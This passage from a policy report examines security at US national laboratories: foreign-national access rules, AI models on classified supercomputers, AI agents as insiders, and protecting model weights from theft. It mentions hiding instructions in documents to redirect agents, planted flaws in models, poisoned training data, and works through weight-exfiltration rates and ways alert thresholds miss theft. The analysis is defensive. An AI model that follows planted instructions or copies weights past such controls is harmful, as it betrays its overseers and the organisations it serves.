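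A large exemption covers user facilities, which are expensive machines, such as supercomputers and X-ray sources, that DOE opens to outside scientists. Research under a user agreement at one of these facilities does not need the matrix review if the facility belongs to a laboratory outside NNSA. The rest of the order still applies, including the questionnaire and the indices check.

If Berkeley wanted to hire a Chinese researcher to develop an AI method that the matrix restricts, an under secretary would have to approve. No under secretary would be involved if the same researcher stayed at a university and developed the method on Berkeley's supercomputer under a user agreement. This distinction is easier to defend as a way to protect the laboratory's unpublished projects, which an outside user need not see, than as a way to protect the AI method, which the researcher would know equally well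 in both cases.

### A doctoral student asks for computer time

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa wants to train an AI model to predict how battery materials behave. The student's professor already leads a project at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF).

Under OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), the student applies for an account online and the professor approves it. OLCF's policy guide excludes applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, though the 2024 agreement omits Sudan. China is on neither list, but because it is a country of risk, DOE's order still requires the student to complete the questionnaire and pass the indices check before getting access. The professor must tell OLCF if the project changes so the laboratory can reconsider whether export controls apply. A switch from batteries to missile materials, for instance, could end the student's part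 in the project.

NERSC, the center at Berkeley, has similar rules. Its *Appropriate Use Policy* generally permits foreign nationals to use its machines from the United States or abroad, but warns that US rules may exclude citizens of sanctioned countries and affiliates of restricted organizations. The student's ties to a Chinese university could therefore matter as much as their citizenship. According to Berkeley Lab's *Confidential Sensitive and Proprietary Info*, NERSC's systems also contain technology from the manufacturer Cray that foreign nationals can't access without an export license. Without one, the student could presumably run programs on the machines but not study how some of their parts work.

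The order applies less predictably to people who never visit. Berkeley Lab says its treatment of remote users depends on the systems and information involved. At Argonne, project leaders are responsible for keeping their members' foreign-national approvals up to date (ALCF, 2026), which a busy professor with 15 students may not do reliably.

An account also puts the student on the same machine as people doing more sensitive work. OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn users that open and sensitive projects may run at the same time, and that foreign nationals may be logged in. OLCF relies on access controls to keep the projects apart. Los Alamos once relied on a software barrier too. Wen Ho Lee got around it, but unlike the student, he was allowed to use both sides.

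At Los Alamos, the student would need a waiver even to meet a collaborator in a non-public office. The law bans admitting people to places, so it does not clearly cover a remote account. The order forbids "access" to the laboratory's facilities and elsewhere treats remote use as access, so DOE could read the order's ban more broadly. Even if DOE allowed the account, an AI project in a restricted area would go to an under secretary, because the user-facility exemption excludes NNSA's laboratories. The student could not use the classified machines, because a Q clearance requires US citizenship.

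Other applicants would get different answers:

| Applicant | Account at Oak Ridge | Non-public office at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | Possible after an indices check | Only with a waiver |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Possible after an indices check | The law allows it after review; DOE's order is unclear |
| Canadian citizen born in China | Possible after an indices check | Possible after review |
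| Iranian citizen on a student visa | No | Only with a waiver |
| US citizen born in China | No foreign-national review | No foreign-national review |

The rules for remote computing may tighten further. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

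### How many people are involved?

At the February 2025 hearing, Senator Cotton said that about 8,000 of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign visitors in the latest year on record were Chinese or Russian, which he described as one in every five foreign scientists in an American national laboratory. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee had originally written that about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to laboratories' "premises, information, or technology" in fiscal year 2023. That broader wording would include someone who only logged in from a university.

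DOE later supplied more detailed figures for Chinese nationals, which senators Mike Lee and Cotton published in June 2026. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) gives these approximate totals for fiscal year 2025:

| Type of access | Chinese nationals |
|---|---:|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment | 2,100 |
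| Use of on-site research facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 times |

The last row counts uses, not people, so the column can't be summed. These figures are also hard to compare with the 2023 total, which combined Chinese and Russian citizens. The 2,100 employees are about 2 percent of DOE's roughly 95,000 contractor employees, but their share at the open-science laboratories must be higher, because the 95,000 includes workers at weapons plants and cleanup sites.

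Some of the 2,100 may hold green cards. DOE treats permanent residents as foreign nationals, but Cotton said at the hearing that his concern did not extend to them. If DOE's figures include them, the group he wants to exclude is smaller than the letter suggests.

These totals measure opportunities for theft. They don't show how many visitors took anything, and neither the hearing nor the letter offered an estimate.

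### Talent programs and the "Los Alamos Club"

Dabbar testified that when he joined DOE, its rules allowed a laboratory scientist to work for China at the same time. DOE barred its laboratory employees from foreign talent programs in 2019, a year after Turab Lookman of Los Alamos lied about his involvement with one. It also stopped funding university researchers who took money from China's Thousand Talents program. DOE defines a talent program as any effort that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds to recruit scientists or students. Recruits may receive a salary, a research budget, free travel or an honorary title.

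The definition is so broad that, read literally, it could cover an ordinary government scholarship. DOE acknowledges that only some of these programs try to acquire technology or ask members to conceal their participation. Visitors from countries of risk answer questions about such ties, but the ties do not automatically disqualify them, which seems sensible. A ban is easier to justify for employees, because someone paid by two employers may owe both the same discovery.

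Geraldine Richmond, a former DOE under secretary in the Biden administration, told senators she had recently received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work in China.

The best-known study of the problem is a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a company that sells businesses and governments research on foreign threats. *The Los Alamos Club* identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Some later worked on hypersonic missiles, earth-penetrating warheads and quieter submarines. At least 59 joined the Thousand Talents program. Only 15 of the 162 had been permanent staff, and at least one of those had held a Q clearance.

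That is about five returning scientists a year. Going home is legal, and Strider did not show that all 162 took secrets. But its report is good evidence that experience at a weapons laboratory can help another country's military even if nobody steals a document. The ban at the weapons laboratories now blocks most of the temporary appointments through which many of these scientists came. It would probably not have stopped the scientist with the Q clearance, who must have been a US citizen.

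### What the laboratories would lose

American science depends heavily on people born abroad. Richmond told the senators that immigrants make up 19 percent of the country's science and technology workforce, and 60 percent of its workers with doctorates in computer science and mathematics. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, two of the most important physicists in the Manhattan Project, came from countries that were at war with the United States.

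Most Chinese graduates also stay in the United States. Richmond said that 88 percent of those who held Chinese citizenship when they graduated were still in the country after five years, and 81 percent after ten. These figures are less relevant to a visiting professor with a job and family in Shanghai.

Keeping people out can also backfire. Senator Bill Cassidy mentioned a scientist who helped build China's missile program after losing his American clearance, apparently Qian Xuesen. Qian, a rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, lost it in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The US government kept him from leaving for five years, then deported him. Few returning scientists have helped China more, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

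Cotton and his allies reply that China's intelligence law obliges its citizens to cooperate with its spies, so even an honest scientist with a clean record could come under pressure later. Cotton also objected that Chinese laboratories do not admit Americans in return. Richmond had visited some in 2010, but nobody at the hearing argued that the exchange was balanced. Unequal access is a good reason to bargain harder, but it does not settle whether a particular Chinese chemist's work at Berkeley benefits the United States more than China.

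Research can be worth stealing even if it will be published, according to Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's top counterintelligence officer for East Asia. A paper leaves out much of what makes an experiment work, including the practical tricks and the failed attempts, and she said those are often what people steal. This is the best answer to defenders of openness, who often say that such research offers little to steal, and it supports protecting certain projects before publication. Puglisi opposed shutting out foreign scientists altogether and thought only China would benefit from doing so.

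### Should the ban cover all 17 laboratories?

In March 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would bar scientists from the four covered nations and Cuba from every national laboratory unless they received a waiver (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Colleagues*, 2025). A similar measure had passed the Senate Intelligence Committee 17 to 0 the year before but did not become law. Lee's office said in June 2026 that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the bill. Representative Pat Harrigan was leading a House version by August.

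The House bill would also end access that DOE has already approved. The Secretary of Energy could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks to security and the economy. The Secretary would have to consult the department's intelligence director first and tell Congress within 30 days. Dabbar supports this approach because officials would have to justify each exception instead of each refusal.

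Supporters have tied the proposal to AI. In January 2026, senators cited DOE's new AI program, the Genesis Mission, in urging the department to keep Chinese nationals out of the laboratories (Office of Senator James Lankford, *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*). They also argued that Chinese nationals were arriving faster than DOE could vet them, MeriTalk reported. Berkeley's 60-day waits make this plausible, though long waits don't necessarily mean the vetting is poor.

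A general ban would be much harder to run than the one at the weapons laboratories. Chinese nationals alone held about 3,400 jobs and long assignments in fiscal year 2025. If most needed waivers, senior officials would have to approve thousands of cases quickly or lose many working scientists. DOE could target the risk more precisely by ending the user-facility exemption for the most sensitive subjects in its matrix. The battery student would then wait for an under secretary's decision only if the AI method itself were restricted, and most other Chinese scientists who use these machines could continue as before.

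## How are AI models at the laboratories protected today?

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all use commercial AI models, and at least one of OpenAI's runs on a classified supercomputer. Much of the protection for these models comes from rules DOE already had for people, networks and nuclear data. DOE designed those rules around people who handle secrets, but an AI model is itself worth stealing, and some models can now open files and run programs unattended.

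### Why the file is nearly the whole model

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A company sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, according to *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View.

Copying a trained model takes little time or equipment. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit network connection could move it in about four and a half hours. By comparison, Wen Ho Lee spent nearly 40 hours downloading less than one gigabyte.

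A thief would still need suitable chips and software to run a stolen model, but these are much easier to get than the plutonium, factories and designers that someone who stole a weapon code would need. The thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company that built it could not switch off the copy or see how anyone was using it.

Most customers never receive the model's weights, but send text to the company's computers and get text back. This protects the weights, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic caught three Chinese companies that had generated over 16 million conversations with its Claude models for this purpose, according to *The classified frontier*.

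### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised a "careful and selective review" of nuclear security uses, with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

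In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of a model called o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff could not download the weights because the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, has no connection to the wider internet. It is unclear when Venado became classified. Vox says August, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced late that month that it had happened "earlier this year". The laboratory planned to use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

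Scientists type questions to the model from their desks, much as they would with the public version of ChatGPT, so they can use it without being able to open the file that contains it. An administrator who manages the machine's storage may well be able to copy that file, so administrators are more important to watch than users.

Guards protected OpenAI's model weights on the way to Los Alamos. Since then, the weights' safety has depended on the access controls of the Venado supercomputer and the people who run them. DOE's two-person rules cover nuclear explosives and nuclear material, not commercial models. The Sigma categories don't apply either, because the model is not nuclear weapon data when it arrives. Los Alamos may have stricter local rules, or OpenAI may have required some in its contract, but neither described any when they announced the project.

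OpenAI also did not say whether all of its staff on the project need clearances. Under DOE's existing rules, an engineer who comes to repair the system could not look at secret weapon data without a Q clearance and a need-to-know. The engineers who trained o3 at the company's own offices never see the laboratory's data and don't need clearances for that work. But if one of them had planted a flaw in the model, the flaw would have reached the laboratory in the briefcase that carried the model.

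### Other models, and models trained on secrets

Sandia set up its own copy of ChatGPT in a separate part of Microsoft's cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC AI* (2026) describes a service that checks a user's identity before giving access to commercial models and to open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has also supplied Claude to Livermore for research in areas including nuclear deterrence, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*. That doesn't necessarily mean Claude runs on classified machines.

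In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon, for Secret Restricted Data. It is the first cloud NNSA has authorized for such data across the weapons complex, and it will connect laboratories and plants that used to rely more on separate systems. NNSA did not say in the announcement which Amazon employees, if any, can administer it. According to NNSA (2026), Los Alamos is also due to get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. One is for weapons research and the other for more open science.

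The laboratories also want to train models on their own secrets. In a pilot project led by Sandia, they built a prototype using federated learning, Sandia Lab News reports. With this method, each site trains the model on its own data and shares the changes to the weights instead of the data.

A model trained on weapon designs would probably have to be classified, because people can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data. The law would then protect its weights much more clearly than those of a commercial model on the same machine.

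Classifying the model file would not keep the compartments inside it separate. If designers trained one model on six projects, a physicist with a need-to-know for one might get answers that draw on the other five, with no colleague there to refuse the request. A safer design would keep restricted documents outside the model and let it search only those the user is authorized to read. This matters more as the laboratories digitize their archives. Tri-Valley CAREs, an advocacy group that monitors Livermore, notes that DOE plans to turn old weapons records into searchable files.

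### What the Genesis Mission requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. DOE leads it and must build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that links the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal data, AI models and automated experiments.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative in April 2026, and *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put it at $5 billion in July. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects, and Livermore leads ten. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a Genesis consortium in October.

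Executive Order 14363, which Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces, contains three main security requirements:

- The platform must meet applicable classification rules, supply chain requirements and federal cybersecurity standards.
- Partners from outside the government must follow "uniform and stringent" rules for data access and cybersecurity, and comply with privacy and export control law.
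- DOE must set up procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators.

The order doesn't define "highest standards", and LawAI points out that it doesn't refer to any new or existing regulations. The phrase is very unlikely to mean that everyone needs a Q investigation, because the same order calls for students and interns to have access to the platform.

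Trump gave DOE 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform but set no deadline for the vetting procedures. DOE must report to the president every year on six subjects, including research results, partnerships and how many people use the platform, but security incidents and vetting are not among them. A delay in vetting would therefore be easier to overlook than a delay in the demonstration.

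*The Genesis Mission Platform*, the Department of Energy's public description of the system, covers its purpose and equipment but not who may use it. The department's 2026 orders on foreign nationals and site security still apply at the laboratories, whose machines make up much of the platform.

In their announcements about Venado, the classified cloud and the platform, officials did not disclose who may copy a model's weights, whether a second person must approve the copy, or how DOE vets outside users of the platform. DOE could presumably publish a general rule for copying a model, since it already publishes its rules for how close a person may stand to an exposed nuclear explosive. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, such as a list of administrators, which would help a spy.

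### Public weights and private suppliers

DOE wants the weights of some Genesis models to be public. It is developing one, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee, and has invited outside organizations to contribute data and models (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). The risk to these models is tampering rather than theft, since anyone can download them. A contributor could supply corrupted data that makes the model give wrong answers on certain subjects, so checking where the data came from is more useful than guarding the finished model.

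The laboratories also depend on the security of the companies that make the commercial models they use. NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, complained in September that suppliers sometimes fail to tell customers about a breach until it is in the news. Wilkinson (2026), in *Nuclear agency’s top IT official*, also reports that a small firm had found an "incredible risk" at one of NNSA's system providers after other checks had missed it. Wolff did not name the provider, but said NNSA was ending its use of that company while much of the government still relied on it. A leak of the supplier's copy of a model would expose the model even if the laboratory's own copy were secure.

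### Who is on the platform?

The platform brings together people whom DOE has usually handled under separate rules:

| Group | Main existing rules | Access they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared laboratory staff | The clearance order, plus the weapon data orders | Classified systems, within need-to-know |
| Uncleared laboratory staff | The insider threat order and rules on sensitive unclassified information | Unclassified systems |
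| University users who are US citizens | Mainly the facility's user agreement | Unclassified systems |
| Company engineers | The clearance order for classified work, otherwise their company's agreement with the laboratory | Depends on the work |
| Foreign nationals | The foreign national access order, plus the ban at the weapons laboratories | Unclassified systems, usually after review |

One person can belong to more than one group. For example, an engineer at an AI company who is a Chinese citizen is subject to the foreign access order and cannot get a Q clearance, even if the project needs them.

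The least vetted group seems to be US citizens at universities. An American doctoral student needs no clearance to get an account at Oak Ridge and is exempt from the review that a Chinese student in the same research group must pass. This level of vetting may be enough for battery research, but it seems weak for a platform that was promised to have the highest standards of vetting.

### Is an AI agent an insider?

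An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database or starting a simulation, and then choose its next step. The Genesis order requires DOE to provide agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows. Los Alamos expects the processors in Mission and Vision to run agents, according to its news page.

National policy defines an insider as "any person" with authorized access, so an AI agent with an account is not one. The executive order has general requirements for cybersecurity and for authorizing users, but no rule on whether an agent needs its own account, what it may open, or who is responsible for it. NNSA and Los Alamos did not discuss agents' permissions when they announced the classified cloud and the model on Venado.

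This gap is fairly small when an agent works through someone's account. Suppose the Livermore physicist tells an agent to find old test data, and the agent copies a restricted file to the wrong place. The physicist is an insider, and an unwitting mistake still counts as an insider threat. Monitoring is harder because an agent might open 5,000 files overnight, which would be alarming in a human. If security staff raise the threshold for alerts to avoid constant false alarms, a thief using the same account could copy thousands of files without setting one off.

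The gap is wider if a whole team shares an agent that has its own account. The agent has no clearance file, and supervisors can't watch it for warning signs such as resentment, as they would an employee. Accounts for automatic tasks such as backups have long existed, but a backup program does the same thing every night, while an agent's behavior varies with what it reads. An outsider might redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a document, much as they might manipulate an employee with a phishing email.

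DOE could close most of this gap without redefining software as a person. It could make a named, cleared employee responsible for each agent, and record the agent's actions separately from the employee's so that investigators can tell them apart. It could also limit each agent to the files its current task requires. That last limit would make agents somewhat less useful to scientists, because an agent confined to one project can't find solutions that another project has already worked out.

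## Would these practices work for AI researchers and model weights?

Some of the weapons laboratories' practices would suit AI companies well, and the best example is requiring several people to approve each copy of a model's weights. Other practices would transfer badly, because a company's weights are not classified, so its staff can't get clearances to handle them, and many of its researchers were born abroad. Also, much of what a rival would want is knowledge, which a researcher can take to a new job without copying anything.

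### Five levels of security for weights

Most discussion of this problem starts from a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and described five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company at level 2 follows good ordinary practice but has no real defense against its own staff, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

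The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state. Only two of the experts specialized in insider threats, so RAND's advice on personnel draws on less expertise than its advice on computers.

Some developers may not meet even the lower levels. Level 2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still had them on their own laptops.

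RAND also counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already been permanently leaked. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. That employee was an insider by DOE's definition, but vetting Mistral's own staff would not have covered a customer's employees.

### How Google lost its chip designs

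The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes fairly extensive security at Google, which logged file transfers, limited sensitive files to people whose jobs required them, and compared where employees badged in with where they logged in.

Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential files. In May 2022 he began copying text from them into the Notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs, and uploading those to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued for a year and took more than 1,000 files, according to a later US Department of Justice indictment. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

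Weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent almost five months in China that winter and met investors there on the startup's behalf. In 2023 he founded his own company. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google caught Ding uploading more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times'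 *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

Google therefore had the evidence all along, much as Los Alamos had its 1993 alert about Wen Ho Lee. Google's monitoring flagged Ding once, but the company found the records of his first year of copying only after the news from Beijing. A company could cheaply avoid this delay by searching an employee's whole transfer history as soon as it catches one suspicious upload.

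A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jurors that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Poritz, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), and he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

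Ding received one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Pedro Mascheroni, by comparison, got five years for his offer to Venezuela. The two crimes differ in many ways, but such a short sentence for stealing from one of the world's largest AI developers is unlikely to deter many people.

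### Clearances without classified information

DOE can classify nuclear information that a private company produces, but no equivalent law covers AI models as such. Under the presidential order on other classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's weights are normally a trade secret, so the company has no grounds for requesting clearances for the people who handle them. OpenAI has researchers with clearances for its work with the weapons laboratories, but those clearances do not determine who can access the weights at its own offices.

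A company can check criminal records, degrees and references on its own, but it cannot search intelligence files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper published in July 2026, takes up this problem and adapts the five levels to research methods. It recommends that companies screen new staff starting at level 3 and, at level 5, allow only people with a clearance or an equivalent check to work on certain methods. It describes even that restriction as an imperfect defense against a planted spy.

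A clearance investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing against Ding, since prosecutors said his thefts began in 2022. The citizenship rule would have excluded him, along with every honest engineer who held the same citizenship.

Delay would be another cost, since a researcher with several job offers may not wait months for an investigation.

### A reliability program for a few dozen people

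The Human Reliability Program's yearly assessments are expensive per person, but AI companies might be able to afford something similar because so few people need the most dangerous kinds of access. At level 3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights. Another 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own programs on them under strict limits on output. Even without overlap, these groups would total 170 people, compared with about 11,000 in DOE's program.

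Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

The medical part would transfer least well. DOE worries about drinking and hallucinogens partly because an impaired technician could set off an explosive, and someone who runs a data center poses no such danger. American disability law also generally lets employers require medical examinations of current staff only if the examinations are job-related and necessary for the business. A company might be able to justify them for the 20 people who can copy weights, but probably not for every engineer.

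The supervisor's yearly review would be easier to adopt. A manager could ask about outside jobs, foreign offers and long trips. Ding might have lied, but investigators can use a recorded lie, as the prosecutions at DOE's laboratories showed. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory vacations and job rotation. Banks have long used compulsory vacations to catch embezzlers, because whoever fills in may notice something odd in the accounts.

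### Compartments and ideas in people's heads

Weights are fairly easy to compartmentalize because they are large files that most employees never need to read directly, and a company can keep them in a few places. Research methods are much harder to confine because they appear in code, documents, chat messages and conversations, and many people need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal these methods, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or over dinner.

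Obtaining an AI developer's methods could save a rival a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival two years behind that obtained all the missing methods could train an equally good model with about one thirty-sixth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The real saving would be smaller, because the rival would have discovered some of the methods independently and read about others.

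The RAND team recommends stricter compartments at each level. At level 2, researchers informally limit sensitive work to the teams that need it. At level 3, the company defines formal compartments and keeps lists of who may enter them. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule would hurt AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. It would also conflict with how companies now use AI assistants to write code, because an assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's method to another. From level 4 upward, the RAND team would therefore ban assistants that run on outside computers.

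Compartments limit what each person learns but can't stop anyone from leaving. Warhead designers have few other possible employers, while AI researchers can often join a competitor in the same city, and California law voids most noncompete agreements. Departing researchers aren't allowed to take documents, but they still know which experiments failed.

AI companies have set up something like a compartment for one especially dangerous kind of knowledge. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also withholding their methods. They did not explain how they choose or vet the people who may see the findings.

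The secrecy does not have to last long. The weaknesses are mathematical, so other researchers could discover them independently, and both companies expect to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, though much of the world will take longer. Still, keeping a secret for a year or two is far easier than the laboratories' task of protecting a warhead design that may stay dangerous for half a century.

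### Several people to approve a copy

RAND would extend the two-person rule to files, which DOE mostly does not do. From level 3, anyone who wants to make a full copy of the weights must get approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no one may have a way around the rule.

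This should work well because a company rarely has a legitimate reason to copy a whole model. It might do so when opening a new data center. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter protections for new models included two-party authorization for access to weights.

An approval requirement works only if approvers check requests carefully, and approvers who know the requester well may not. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought of it as a harmless favor. Someone who would do that might also click "approve" for a friend in a hurry. A company could reduce this risk by having the system assign an approver from another team.

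### Slowing the data down

As with weapon codes, an inventory will not reveal that someone has copied a model, but the model's size helps defenders somewhat. If a company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, it has more time to notice a theft before the thief has copied everything.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could send them out in about 44 hours, less than a weekend. At one megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

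A thief may not need the whole file, however. RAND warns that compressed models with only four bits per weight still perform decently. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed version is a quarter of the size:

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed model (0.5 TB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
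| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 167 years | 42 years |

The gigabyte quota and the limit of 50 accounts are both examples from RAND. They stop a single dishonest researcher very effectively, but a hacker who took over all 50 accounts could still remove the compressed model in ten months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the model's size per year. Fifty full quotas would add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of this model, so a company would need much smaller quotas or fewer accounts to meet that target.

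A limit on outgoing data is useful only if the company notices the theft before the copy is complete. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. A limit that kept a thief from finishing in that time would have to be about 0.3 megabits a second for the full model, or 0.08 for the compressed one. A steady stream of weights would probably be more conspicuous than Ding's documents, so a company might catch it sooner.

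RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. Anthropic's May 2025 protections included early controls of this kind on outgoing data. The limits would not stop someone who plugs a two-terabyte drive into an open port, as the archivist at Los Alamos did with a smaller drive. They also do not protect research methods, since a researcher can explain a valuable idea in half an hour.

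### Watching people who move large files all day

Software like DOE's, which can record a user's screen, might have caught Ding pasting confidential text into his notes. Google's system focused on file transfers, and he changed the files before transferring them.

More recording would also produce more alerts. AI researchers routinely move huge files and use them in unusual ways, so unusual behavior is a weak sign of theft. As with the polygraph, even a fairly accurate alarm will mostly flag innocent people if thieves are rare.

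RAND proposes a promising way to reduce the false alarms. From level 3, researchers would use the weights only through programs that let them run or adjust the model without reading the file. If nobody normally reads the file, an attempt to read it is a strong signal. However, much existing software for debugging, and for studying how a model reaches its answers, needs full access. Safety researchers use the same software, so this control could slow some of the work meant to make the models safer. RAND's alternative for them is a room with no outside connections, which would be costly and hard to scale up.

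### Limits on nationality

A ban like the one at the weapons laboratories would hurt AI companies far more. A former DOE under secretary told senators in 2025 that immigrants make up 60 percent of U.S. workers with doctorates in computer science and mathematics. That figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many of these immigrants have become citizens and could get clearances. It also leaves out researchers without doctorates.

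A company could not easily impose such a ban by itself. Federal law generally forbids employers from rejecting green-card holders because they aren't citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship.

Google has used a milder rule based on location. According to the US Department of Justice, it automatically limited network access for employees traveling to certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies equally to a Chinese engineer visiting family and an American on vacation, and it offers protection if a laptop is seized or hacked abroad. It is less useful against someone who copies everything before leaving.

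Ding's case is weak evidence for a ban based on nationality. He was Chinese and planned to use Google's technology in China, but he seems to have acted out of ambition, and the judge found no sign of government direction. An American engineer with an offer from a Chinese startup could have done the same. But one case can't show how often foreign governments pressure employees, and the families of Chinese AI researchers are no safer from that pressure than those of weapons scientists.

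### Should the government vet AI researchers?

The best argument for government vetting is that companies cannot defend themselves against foreign intelligence services on their own. Only the government knows much about whom those services have recruited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help, and they advise companies that might need those measures to start planning years ahead.

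The same measures illustrate what critics fear. At level 4, researchers would report their relationships, submit their publications for review, and accept strict rules on foreign travel and social media. Level 5 could include living quarters on site. The team takes no position on whether such protection is worthwhile. Its 20 workshop participants included only one person with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so it heard little from the people who would have to follow these rules.

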